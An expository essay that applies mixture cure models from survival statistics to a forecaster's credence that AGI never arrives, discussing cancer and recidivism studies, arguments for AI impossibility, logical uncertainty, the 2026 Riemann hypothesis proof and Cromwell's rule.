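# Cure Fractions and the Probability That AGI Never Arrives

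## Survival curves that level off and the cure fraction

A cure model is a statistical model of the time until some event, for populations in which some members will never have the event. In the usual example, cancer, some patients relapse after treatment and others never do. The share who never relapse is the cure fraction, written π. Statisticians have fitted such models since 1949, first to cancer patients and later to released prisoners, unemployed workers and machines.

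People who forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI) sometimes arrive at the same formula. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) forecast when AGI will arrive, starting with a 10% probability that it is impossible in the central version and 20% in the version with the lowest estimates. If a forecaster gives AGI a 20% probability of never arriving and spreads the other 80% over future years, the probability that AGI is still absent starts at 1, falls over time, and levels off at 0.2. If a hospital cures 20% of its patients, the share who have not relapsed follows a curve of the same shape.

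So "20% of patients are cured" and "there is a 20% probability that AGI never arrives" share the same mathematics, but the first is a proportion of patients and the second is a person's degree of confidence. To work out how much of what statisticians know about cure fractions also applies to the probability that AGI never arrives, we need some vocabulary.

The survival function, S(t), is the probability that the event has not happened by time t. If S(5) = 0.7 for relapse after an operation, 70% of patients go at least five years without a relapse. The name comes from studies of death, but the event can be anything with a date, such as a return to prison or the failure of a pump. The hazard is the rate at which the event happens at a given time among those who have not had it yet. With a hazard of 0.02 a year, about 20 of every 1,000 people who start the year event-free have the event that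 year. Each function determines the other through S(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the cumulative hazard, the hazard summed from time 0 to time t.

When a study's follow-up ends, some individuals have usually not had the event, so their true event time is unknown (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003, *Survival Analysis Part I*). Statisticians call these observations censored. A patient who had surgery in 2020 and is well when the study closes in 2026 is censored at six years. The data show only that any relapse would come later than that.

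A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, so someone who puts 0.7 on rain tomorrow has a credence of 0.7 in rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a speaker who strongly believes that they are alive and is less confident that their next conference talk will go well. Davidson describes the forecast's probabilities as "reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances", so the 20% is a credence. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. A program that only plays chess would not qualify, but a program would if it could do the work of accountants, lawyers and research chemists, and nearly all other mental work, at their wages or less.

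### How a curve can stop falling

Ordinary survival curves go to zero. With a constant hazard of 0.02 a year, half of a group has the event within 35 years, and eventually everyone does. A curve levels off above zero only if the cumulative hazard, H(t), stays finite. If the floor is 0.2, H(t) rises towards −ln 0.2, about 1.61, so the hazard in the group as a whole must fall towards zero. The simplest explanation is that some members of the group were never at risk.

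Cure models write that explanation down as a hidden yes-or-no status. Let B = 1 for a unit (a patient, say) that will have the event at some time and B = 0 for one that never will, and let π be the probability that B = 0 for a unit drawn at random. There are then two ways to be event-free at time t. The unit may be cured, in which case it is event-free at every t. Or it may be uncured and still waiting, which has the probability S_u(t), the survival function of the uncured alone. Weighting the two cases by their shares gives

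S(t) = P(B = 0) × 1 + P(B = 1) × S_u(t) = π + (1 − π)S_u(t).

In the mixture formula, S_u(t) goes to zero as t grows, because every uncured unit eventually has the event, so S(t) goes to π.

Suppose there are 1,000 patients, π = 0.2, and the uncured have a constant hazard of 0.02 a year, so that S_u(t) = exp(−0.02t).

| Year | Cured | Uncured, no event yet | All event-free | S(t) | S(t) if nobody were cured |
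|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 200 | 655 | 855 | 0.855 | 0.819 |
| 25 | 200 | 485 | 685 | 0.685 | 0.607 |
| 50 | 200 | 294 | 494 | 0.494 | 0.368 |
| 100 | 200 | 108 | 308 | 0.308 | 0.135 |
| 200 | 200 | 15 | 215 | 0.215 | 0.018 |
| 300 | 200 | 2 | 202 | 0.202 | 0.002 |

The bottom rows have no practical use in medicine, because no patient lives 300 years. They make more sense for a forecaster, who can read the same S(t) column as credences that AGI is still absent at time t.

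The last two columns are hard to tell apart for the first decade or so, and the floor becomes obvious only after most of the uncured patients have had the event. In the first 50 years 506 patients have the event, in the next 50 years another 186, and after that 108, for a total of 800. The probabilities in a distribution over dates normally add up to 1, but here they add up to 0.8 because 200 of the 1,000 patients never have the event. Statisticians call such a distribution improper and assign the missing 0.2 to an event time of infinity. This makes the average waiting time for the whole group infinite, although the median is 49 years.

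The hidden split is an assumption that the curve does not prove. A group of 1,000 identical patients, none of them immune on the first day, would produce exactly the same S(t) column above if each patient's hazard started at 0.016 a year and faded at the right rate, to 0.012 by year 50 and 0.007 by year 100. About 200 of them would never have the event, but only by luck, and on the first day there would be no fact about which ones they would be. A second family of cure models, called promotion time models, fits this picture. *Cure models in survival analysis* (Amico and Van Keilegom, 2017) describes them with the formula S(t) = exp(−θF(t)), where F(t) rises from 0 to 1. The cumulative hazard then rises to θ and stops, and a share exp(−θ) never has the event. Setting θ = 1.61 gives 20% again.

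Cancer treatment can go on for years, and a patient may be cured at any point during it, so sorting patients into cured and uncured at diagnosis is partly a convenience. The mixture formula can still fit the data well, and it still gives a usable estimate of the final cured share. But a good fit doesn't show that each patient's outcome was already determined at diagnosis.

### From breast cancer to prisons

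Boag's 1949 analysis of cancer patients seems to have been the first cure model, according to *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis* (Maller, Resnick and colleagues, 2024). Boag collected records from several centres in England and noticed that the survival times of patients who died fit a lognormal distribution quite well (the logarithms of the times formed a bell curve). Boag reasoned that if most patients in a sample had been treated early in the disease, then after ten years the deaths would show the same sort of distribution, but a large group would still be alive and free of symptoms. One should then conclude that "a proportion of the patients was permanently cured by the treatment".

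Boag fitted a lognormal distribution, with some of the probability placed at infinity, to survival data from 121 women with breast cancer. Maller and colleagues reanalyzed the data and estimated the cured share at 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.48, which is wide because the sample is small. The survival curve is nearly flat after 90 months, but one woman died at 120.6 months, so not everyone who survived to 90 months was cured.

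Berkson and Gage's version, published in 1952, gave the uncured an exponential distribution, which has the constant hazard of the table above. Both of these early models used the same cured share for every patient; later statisticians let it vary with patients' characteristics. The models then spread well beyond medicine. Economists call them split population models, and engineers speak of limited-failure populations. Amico and Van Keilegom list uses that include modeling the time until a bank fails, a customer makes a warranty claim or a person marries.

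Released prisoners make a good comparison with cancer patients because modelling their outcomes required no new biology. In *Predicting Criminal Recidivism Using "Split Population" Survival Time Models*, Schmidt and Witte (1987) studied people who left North Carolina prisons between July 1977 and June 1978. A search of state records in April 1984, 70 to 81 months after their release, showed who had gone back. They first fitted five survival distributions without a cured share, all of which imply that every released prisoner eventually returns. None fitted adequately. The exponential model implied that 94% would be back in prison within 25 years, and the lognormal implied 78%.

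Schmidt and Witte then added one parameter, the share of prisoners who would ever return to prison. They estimated this share at 0.45 in the lognormal model, which implies a cure fraction of 55%. When they tested the predictions on 3,078 people whose data they had not used to fit the model, the largest gap between the predicted and actual share back in prison fell from 3.7 percentage points to 0.5. This is good evidence that a split between people who return and people who never do describes the first six or seven years. It is weaker evidence about year 25, which nobody had observed for these prisoners, although Schmidt and Witte cite a few much longer studies that suggest an eventual return rate of about one half is reasonable.

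Splitting the population also let them study whether people returned separately from when, which earlier models did not allow. Race and sex affected whether people returned, but not when. Two features of the earlier offence affected the timing among those who did return, with no detectable effect on whether they returned.

### What a cure fraction claims

A cure fraction applies to a defined population and a defined event. The 55% above refers to people released in one state in one twelve-month period. The event is a return to prison in that state, so someone who moved to Ohio and went to prison there would count as cured.

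The cure fraction varies with the population studied, sometimes widely. Wehler, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and modeling 'cure' in early-stage melanoma*, reviewed 26 publications and found cure fractions from 28%, for patients with a high degree of spread to the lymph nodes, to 99%, for patients whose disease was still localized. The figure also depends on whether one counts new patients or survivors. Toffolutti, Guzzinati and colleagues (2023), in *Complete prevalence and indicators of cancer cure*, use "cure fraction" only for new cases and "cure prevalence" for people living with a past diagnosis. For people alive in Italy in 2018 with colorectal cancer at ages 55 to 64, they estimate a cure prevalence of 89%, and 97.5% among those more than five years past diagnosis. The second figure is higher because many of the people who would die of the disease had already died by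 then. A survivor's own probability of being cured rises over time for the same reason.

A cure fraction is a share, so a researcher can check it by following everybody for long enough, counting those who never had the event, and dividing by the total. The hard part of estimating π is following people for long enough, which for some cancers would take longer than a human life. For Italian men diagnosed with any cancer at ages 65 to 74, Toffolutti and colleagues estimate a cure fraction of 41%. Yet they estimate that 49% would still have escaped death from cancer at age 100 if nothing else could kill them. The eight-point difference consists of deaths that the model places beyond age 100, which nobody will be able to count. Prisoners are an easier case because many leave prison young, and a researcher with good records could follow them for decades.

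A cure fraction also doesn't show which individuals are cured. Each unit in the model has a hidden status B, but the data never show it. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the mixture model as a description of proportions in a population and advises against using it to classify individuals. *Treating a systemic disease as a local one*, a 2026 paper on pancreatic cancer, gives real estimates close to the 20% in the opening. They range from 20.4% to 25.2% among patients who had the tumour removed, and the paper warns against reading them as a guarantee for any individual.

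Even so, it is easy to treat the share as a probability. *Prevalence and Cure of Primary Liver Cancer in Italy by Histologic Type*, another 2026 study, defines the cure fraction as the proportion of newly diagnosed patients who will not die of liver cancer, then restates it as the probability of experiencing no excess mortality. This is harmless for patients, because if we pick one at random from the group, knowing nothing else about them, the probability that they are cured equals the cured share. A forecaster has no group of AGIs to pick from, so the 20% needs a different interpretation.

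### Cured as a group and cured as a person

Cancer researchers run into trouble when they mix two senses of "cure." According to Wehler and colleagues, clinicians typically mean that an individual has no disease left, while statisticians mean that the death rate of a group of patients has returned to that of the general population.

The statistical sense needs a small extension of the formula, because cured patients still die of other things. Write S\*(t) for the survival of comparable people without the cancer. The patients' survival is then

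S(t) = S\*(t) × [π + (1 − π)S_u(t)],

where S_u(t) now covers only the extra deaths that the cancer causes. Suppose that 80% of comparable people are alive after ten years and 48% of the patients are. Dividing one by the other gives 0.6, the relative survival. It is this ratio that levels off at π. Once it does, the patients go on dying, but no faster than anyone else.

Medical cure means that every cancer cell is gone. Doctors can seldom establish that, according to the literature that Wehler and colleagues reviewed, because undetectable malignant cells may remain after treatment. Statistical cure means that a group's death rate has returned to that of the general population, and either kind of cure can occur without the other. A patient who still has a few dormant cancer cells may die of a stroke at 85, which doesn't worsen the group's survival figures. Another may be free of cancer but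 so weakened by the treatment that they die early, which keeps the group's death rate above normal. Pancreatic surgery carries risks of this kind, so *Treating a systemic disease as a local one* calls a return to the general population's death rate a demanding threshold. The same paper cites a group of surgical patients of whom 27% were alive after five years, but only 11% were both alive and free of recurrence.

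The familiar five-year rule uses a third sense of "cure". Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe it as a clinical convention, separate from the follow-up that a cure model needs. In acute myeloid leukaemia, for example, doctors typically consider people cured if they survive five years, even though late relapses can happen. Surviving that long does not establish that a person's cancer cells are gone or that the group's death rate has returned to normal.

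### Who is in the flat part of the curve

A relapse proves that a patient was uncured, but no observation can prove that a patient was cured. Cured patients never relapse, so they are always recorded as censored, and uncured patients are recorded the same way if the study ends before they relapse.

Amico and Van Keilegom use simulated data, in which every unit's status is known, to show how cured and uncured units are mixed among the censored ones. They generated 300 units from a model in which 32% are cured and 40% are censored, or about 96 cured units and 120 censored ones. All 96 cured units are among the 120 censored. The other 24 censored units, 8% of the sample, are uncured but had not yet had the event when observation stopped. The remaining 180 units had the event during observation. An analyst who took "no event so far" to mean "cured" would report a cure fraction of 40% and would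 be wrong about one in five of the censored units.

The Kaplan–Meier curve is the standard way to estimate S(t) from censored data. It recalculates the survival probability at each event, using only the units still under observation at that moment, so a unit that drops out early counts only until it leaves. In the simulation the curve ends in a clear plateau, whose height estimates the cure fraction. The estimate is good if all the remaining units are cured, but too high if some are not.

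Amico and Van Keilegom also use the real records of 286 women with breast cancer, where the event is a distant metastasis (a new tumour elsewhere in the body). Of these women, 179 are censored, and 88.3% of the censored times fall after the last observed metastasis. The survival curve levels off at around 60% and stays there for about 2,770 days, or more than seven years. Together with the medical evidence that breast cancer can be cured, this is strong evidence that some of the women are cured. But the data don't show which ones. Two women who both left the study after ten years without a metastasis have identical entries, even if only one of them is cured.

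## What a probability that AGI never arrives is a probability of

The mixture formula in a cure model comes from sorting patients into two groups and weighting each group by its share. A forecaster can derive the same formula by sorting hypotheses.

Let T be the number of years until AGI arrives, with T = ∞ if it never does. Take a list of hypotheses, H₁, H₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true. By the law of total probability,

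P(T > t) = P(H₁)P(T > t | H₁) + P(H₂)P(T > t | H₂) + …

In words, we ask how likely AGI is to be absent at time t under each hypothesis, then average the answers, giving more weight to the likelier hypotheses. The shortest useful list has two entries. Either AGI never arrives, which has credence q, or it arrives at some time, which has credence 1 − q. If it never arrives, it is absent at every t, so that term is q × 1. If it does arrive, the probability that it hasn't yet done so is S_u(t). Adding the two terms gives

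S(t) = q + (1 − q)S_u(t).

This derivation requires only one event and one person whose credences add up to 1, not a population or a random draw from it.

A forecaster could lengthen the list by distinguishing between AGI being fairly easy and AGI being hard, with a constant hazard in each case.

| Hypothesis | Credence | Probability that AGI is absent after 50 years | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
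| AGI never arrives | 0.2 | 1 | 0.200 |
| It is fairly easy (median wait 10 years) | 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| It is hard (median wait 100 years) | 0.3 | 0.707 | 0.212 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.428 |

S_u(50) is then (0.016 + 0.212)/0.8, or about 0.285, and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.285 gives 0.428 again.

A forecaster can illustrate q = 0.2 by imagining a population of 1,000 possible worlds, 200 of which never get AGI. The illustration is harmless, but it can't be evidence for q, because nobody can count the worlds and the forecaster chose 200 because q was already 0.2.

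### A credence that is not a chance

A box holds two trick coins, one with two heads and one with two tails. You take out a coin without looking and toss it. Your credence in heads should be 0.5, but the coin's chance of landing heads is either 1 or 0.

The philosopher David Lewis explained how the two kinds of probability fit together in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980). Lewis's Principal Principle is that if you know the objective chance of an event is x, and have no inside information about how things turn out, your credence in the event should also be x. If you don't know the chance, your credence should be the average of the chances you consider possible, weighted by how likely you think each one is:

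credence in A = Σ x × (credence that the chance of A is x).

If AGI is impossible, the objective chance that it never arrives is 1. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.2 that AGI is impossible and is sure that it will arrive if it is possible. Then q = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. As with the coins, this average is not the chance under either hypothesis. Some hypotheses give intermediate chances, such as an even chance of a permanent worldwide ban, and these go into the same average. A forecaster who has a credence of 0.1 in impossibility and 0.2 in a world with that even chance of a ban, and who is sure that AGI will otherwise arrive, also has q = 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.2.

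Davidson relied on intuition to choose the credences that AGI is impossible. We could show that a cure fraction of 20% was wrong by observing that 40% of patients never relapsed. We can't check a credence of 20% against a frequency in this way, so to criticise it we have to look at the hypotheses it averages over and the reasons for believing them.

### Three claims inside "never"

People who say that AGI will never arrive may mean any of the following:

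- **AGI is impossible.** No amount of effort would produce it.
- **AGI is possible, but nobody ever builds it.** Governments ban it, a catastrophe ends the research, or people give up because it is too difficult or too expensive.
- **AGI arrives, but nobody recognises it.** Machines meet some reasonable definition, and people go on saying that the real thing is still to come.

All of these appear in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, a collection of remarks by people who took part in a survey in the early 2010s (PT-AI is a conference series on the philosophy and theory of AI). The survey asked about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. J. Mark Bishop answered "never" and "zero", because doing many professions at once would take an overall understanding that Bishop could not imagine an algorithm having. An anonymous respondent hoped that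 people would drop the goal, as most had dropped their fantasies of holidays on the moon. Another expected people to decide that whatever tasks machines took over had never been worthy of humans, so nobody would have to admit defeat.

The unrecognised case isn't strictly a way for AGI never to arrive. If a forecaster fixes a definition and a machine meets it, AGI has arrived whether or not anyone agrees. But non-recognition does raise the probability that a forecasting question stays open forever, because the people who judge it keep saying "not yet". A forecaster who includes this in q is forecasting the behaviour of judges as well as machines.

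### People who think AGI is already here

Several writers have said that AGI has already arrived. In April 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen wrote in a blog post, *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?*, that OpenAI's model o3 was AGI. Cowen dismissed benchmarks and said that you know AGI when you see it, a test that judges have used for pornography. In January 2026 Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the investment firm Sequoia Capital published *2026: This is AGI*. They defined AGI as the ability to figure things out, and said that AI agents that can work on a task for a long time meet that definition.

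Four academics, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, made the most careful of these claims in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026). They argued that general intelligence requires breadth across many subjects and enough depth in each. It doesn't require perfection or expertise in everything, since no individual human has those either. They concluded that large language models already meet this standard.

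Marcus (2026) requires more of AGI. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician and the company's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus called this amazing but denied that it meant AGI had arrived, because AGI would not have needed a human mathematician to guide the work. Cowen, Grady and Huang, and Chen and colleagues don't treat the ability to work without human direction as decisive.

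Davidson's definition, with its requirements for both breadth and cost, is stricter than any that AI has supposedly met. Someone could agree with Chen and colleagues about today's models and still give a 20% probability to Davidson's AGI never arriving, because the two views concern different events.

Even a definition that looks precise can leave room for argument. One respondent to the PT-AI survey noticed that "most human professions" depends on how you count. Machines may reach the target fairly soon if "scientist" is one profession, but they have much further to go if it is hundreds, such as nuclear fission researcher. So q should come with a written definition, and preferably a named judge.

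### The argument from complex systems

The best-known recent case for impossibility is *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a book by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith that first appeared in 2022. They restated it in October 2026 and answered some of their critics. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, a living body in a natural and social environment.
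2. Mathematics can describe complex systems only partially and approximately.
3. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
4. To match human intelligence, a computer would need an adequate model of the system that produces it.
5. Therefore no computer will ever match human intelligence.

They use "complex" for systems that evolve, exchange energy with their surroundings, depend on context and have no fixed set of possible states. They rely most on the claim that such systems are non-ergodic, which means that one long history of a system need not look like the average over many copies of it.

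Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round your wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average wealth of a large crowd of gamblers grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a gambler who plays for a long time will see about as many good rounds as bad ones, and so will lose roughly 5% a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) is about 0.949. Almost every gambler eventually loses nearly everything, even though the average keeps growing. Landgrebe and Smith add that real complex systems are worse, because they lack even the regularity of the gamble.

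Machine learning estimates future errors from past ones. A system that does well on its training and test data can be expected to do well in use only if the new data come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human life keeps producing situations outside any distribution anyone has sampled, so good test results don't guarantee that a system will do well in use.

This supports less than Landgrebe and Smith need, because something can succeed without a guarantee that it will. People usually cope with situations unlike anything in their past, though nothing guarantees that they will. Landgrebe and Smith agree, since they define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they say the brain has it. Brains don't have a complete mathematical model of their surroundings, so it must be possible to respond well without one.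 The argument still needs a reason why a machine that learns could not do the same.

Critics have attacked premises 2 and 3 in two ways. One is to cite the universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as you like. Landgrebe and Smith reply, correctly, that these theorems assume a fixed function to approximate and don't show that training will ever find the right network.

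The other attack, from physics, uses the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, according to which a universal quantum computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. The brain is such a system, so a computer could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the equations and the starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody could measure. They add that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one brain's history and would not predict an open environment.

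The point about measurement is good, but it changes the conclusion. Landgrebe and Smith call their thesis "modal and universal", meaning that no machine could ever achieve AGI. Yet they also accept that simulating a brain may be possible in principle, and say their claim is that nobody can obtain the models in practice. Practical obstacles sometimes last forever, so this can still be a reason to raise q, but it is a different kind of reason because it depends on what instruments and methods people will have in a thousand years.

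The argument seems to depend most on premise 4. A chess program can beat a grandmaster without containing any model of a grandmaster. Davidson's definition requires only that software do the work, so a machine could qualify even if its internal workings were nothing like a person's. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) compare machine emulation of the mind with a weather forecast, which captures the weather only in part. A partial emulation might still be enough if the missing parts don't matter for the job.

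An earlier version of the argument ran into this difficulty. *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019) started from the premise that there can be no mathematical model of how people behave in conversation. Since programs implement models, no program could emulate human dialogue, and since AGI would have to emulate it, there could be no AGI. The conclusion follows from the premises, but chatbots that hold long conversations have made the starting premise much harder to believe. Landgrebe and Smith now class language models as partial models of a complex system, which protects the thesis but leaves it unclear how much conversation a machine would have to manage before it counted as evidence against the thesis.

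### The argument from intractability

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, take almost the opposite route. They grant that thinking is a kind of computation, so that human-like AI is possible in principle, and say they have proved that nobody can feasibly build it by machine learning.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has every advantage. Ingenia can draw as many perfect examples of human behaviour as needed, each a pair (s, b) of a situation and what a person did in it. Ingenia can also use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A of limited length that satisfies

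Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all behaviours, B_s contains the ones a human might show in situation s, and n measures how complicated the situations are. If there are 1,000 behaviours and 50 of them are human-like, a program that picked at random would succeed 5% of the time. Ingenia's program has to beat 5% by a margin, ε(n), that doesn't shrink too quickly as situations get more complicated, which is a very weak requirement for calling something human-like.

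The proof works by reduction. It shows that anyone who could solve this problem quickly could also quickly solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem known to be hard. In Perfect-vs-Chance, you receive examples, each a string of bits with a label of 0 or 1. You are promised that either some short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does appreciably better than a coin toss, and you have to work out which. Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for a huge family of problems that computer scientists have failed to solve quickly. Most computer scientists think no such method exists. The argument is that if Ingenia had a fast learning method, we could solve Perfect-vs-Chance by running that method on the examples and checking whether it found a good predictor, so Ingenia can't have one.

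*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies the gap. Ingenia's method only had to learn from human behaviour, but the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution a computer can sample from efficiently, including ones that look like the output of an encryption program. Human behaviour is highly structured (a person playing chess, for instance, nearly always makes legal moves), so a method could work well on it and fail completely on those other distributions.

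Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out things that computers already do. The proof still works if "human behaviour" is replaced with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images, although neural networks learned to classify those photographs years ago. It would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones, which is trivial. Requiring Ingenia's method to work on every distribution could rescue the result, but the theorem would then show only that some functions are unlearnable, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

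A repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of "human-like", and it would have to allow for learning methods that happen to suit the problem, as some neural networks suit images. It would also have to show more than that a few parts of human behaviour are unlearnable. No machine can learn to predict what someone will write while encrypting messages with a secret random key, but nobody would conclude from this that AGI is out of reach. Guerzhoy is also clear that nobody has proved the opposite, that human behaviour is easy enough to learn.

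Even a sound version of the argument would belong under "possible, but nobody ever builds it". It would also apply only to learning to behave as people do, and software could meet Davidson's definition by doing people's work in its own way. Neither argument for impossibility currently justifies anything close to certainty, but both describe ways AGI might turn out to be unreachable, which is a reason to keep q above zero.

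### What the brain proves

The usual argument on the other side is that brains are physical objects and are generally intelligent, so general intelligence is physically possible. Davidson makes this argument in an appendix, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, calling the human brain an existence proof of a generally intelligent system. In a footnote there, Davidson concedes that general intelligence might still be impossible in anything non-biological.

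The argument succeeds against anyone who thinks that no physical thing could be intelligent. But Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, and their claim is about what mathematics can capture, so the existence of brains doesn't refute them.

It also leaves a gap between brains and digital computers. C.D. Spyropoulos, another respondent to the PT-AI survey, doubted that digital machines would ever combine people's many abilities, but thought that biological computers might. If that were right, whether AGI arrived could depend on whether a machine made of living cells counts as a computer running a program. We need a further premise to close the gap, such as that the pattern of the brain's activity matters and its material doesn't. Many scientists accept this, but the brain's existence doesn't prove it.

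Cost is another gap, because under Davidson's definition a machine that could do a lawyer's work for a million dollars an hour would not be AGI. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so intelligence can be cheap in brain tissue, but that is little evidence about the price of imitating it in silicon. If a computer had to track 10²⁶ particles, no budget would be enough. Presumably it would not have to, just as an engineer can predict how a bridge will bend without tracking its atoms, but nobody knows how much detail a machine could safely leave out. Computing has been getting cheaper for decades, so high cost is a weaker reason to expect "never" than "not soon". It supports "never" only if the price of running such a machine stops falling before it reaches human wages.

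The brain therefore makes one version of impossibility very unlikely but leaves others possible. A forecaster who began with, say, a 10% probability that AGI is impossible could reasonably lower it after thinking about brains, but not to zero.

### Probabilities for mathematical facts

Van Rooij and colleagues presented their result as a theorem, and Landgrebe and Smith describe AGI as mathematically impossible. This creates a puzzle about q, because standard probability theory gives a theorem a probability of 1, since it is true in every possible case, and gives 0 to a statement that contradicts the axioms. If the impossibility of AGI is a mathematical matter, the only permissible credences in it seem to be 0 and 1, and a forecaster who gives it 0.1 has made a mistake.

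But nobody can obey this rule. Whether the millionth decimal digit of π is 7 is a mathematical fact, yet anyone who hasn't calculated it would be foolish to bet everything either way. Philosophers call this kind of doubt logical uncertainty. It would vanish if we could follow all the consequences of what we already know.

Benjamin Kuipers, in the comments that PT-AI collected, recalled David Hilbert's hope of mechanising mathematics, which looked much more plausible in 1900 than in 1935. Between those dates, Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. Kuipers did not think that Gödel's theorem was an obstacle to AI. The lesson for AI was that an obstacle can come from an unexpected direction, and a forecaster in 1900 would have been wise to leave some probability for one.

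The philosopher Ian Hacking's *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) addresses this problem by counting a statement as possible for a person if that person doesn't know it to be false. Standard theory counts a statement as possible if it doesn't contradict logic. People can know two facts without having put them together, so they needn't know everything that follows from what they know. On Hacking's view, a credence of 0.1 that the millionth digit is 7 is reasonable until you do the calculation, and you may change your mind by thinking as well as by observing. His proposal permits intermediate credences, but it doesn't help much in choosing one.

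*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them day by day while it searches for proofs. Each probability is treated as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. Reasonably fast computer programs, called traders, buy and sell tickets at these prices. The prices are acceptable if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

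This one requirement has surprisingly strong consequences. If the digits of π look random to every trader, the price of a ticket on "this digit is 7" must settle near 10 cents for digits too remote to have been worked out, because any other price would let some trader make a steady profit. The price of any provable statement eventually approaches $1, and the price of any refutable one approaches zero. The price of a statement that the axioms neither prove nor refute stays strictly between the two.

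So 0.1 can be a rational credence in a mathematical statement that is false. But the algorithm is far too slow to be practical, and its guarantees mostly concern the long run, so a forecaster today can't use it to work out how probable an impossibility theorem for AGI is. Part of the question is also empirical, because whether machines can learn to do human work depends on what the world and its people are like, which no proof from axioms alone could establish.

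### A proof that nobody would ever find

The Riemann hypothesis shows how many different things a "never" can cover. One version of it concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. If each whole number x had a probability of 1/ln(x) of being prime, independently of the others, we could calculate an expected number of primes up to n. The hypothesis is that the actual number differs from this by little more than √n. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) opens with Bernhard Riemann's remark from 1859 that the hypothesis was "very probable". Riemann then put aside the search for a proof, leaving him with a credence between 0 and 1 in a mathematical statement.

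Suppose that in October 2026 you had given a probability of 15% to "nobody ever finds a proof". Three possibilities would have been mixed together in that number:

- The hypothesis was false, so there was no proof to find.
- It was true, but did not follow from the standard axioms of mathematics.
- A proof existed, but was too hard for anyone to find.

These don't overlap. If the hypothesis had been false, a long enough calculation could have shown it, so it could not have been both false and undecidable. You might have split the 15% into, say, 2%, 3% and 10%, each based on separate evidence, such as computer searches for a counterexample, experience with undecidable statements, and the record of failed attempts. The problem looked hard. In May 2026, *Why no one is trying to solve math’s greatest mystery* (Howlett, 2026) reported that hardly anyone was working on it. According to *Claude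 and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), forecasters on the site Metaculus still expected a solution in the 2040s as of July, and expected one around 2035 just before the announcement.

Levent Alpöge and Claude announced their proof on 20 November 2026. It is more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians checked it with several programs the next day (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). All three parts of the 15% went to zero together, although 167 years without a proof had not eliminated any of them.

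A counterexample, or a demonstration that the axioms don't settle the question, would have raised the probability of "never" to 1. But if a proof existed, nobody could have shown that it was too hard to find, because someone might have found it the following year. Similarly, a sound impossibility theorem for AGI would settle one part of q, but if AGI is possible, no amount of failure could show that we can never build it.

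The question of recognition has a counterpart here too, since anyone who had defined "finding a proof" as "mathematicians understand why it is true" would still be waiting. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge did not publish a version in ordinary mathematical prose, which would have been about 60,000 pages long. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which will probably take years.

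### Whether q can be zero

The statistician Dennis Lindley gave the name "Cromwell's rule" to the advice that you should never assign a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to anything that logic leaves open. In 1650 Oliver Cromwell had begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken. The reason for the rule lies in Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E:

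P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E).

If P(H) is 0, the right-hand side is 0 whatever E is. A forecaster who starts with q = 0 will still have q = 0 after ten thousand years of failure to build AGI.

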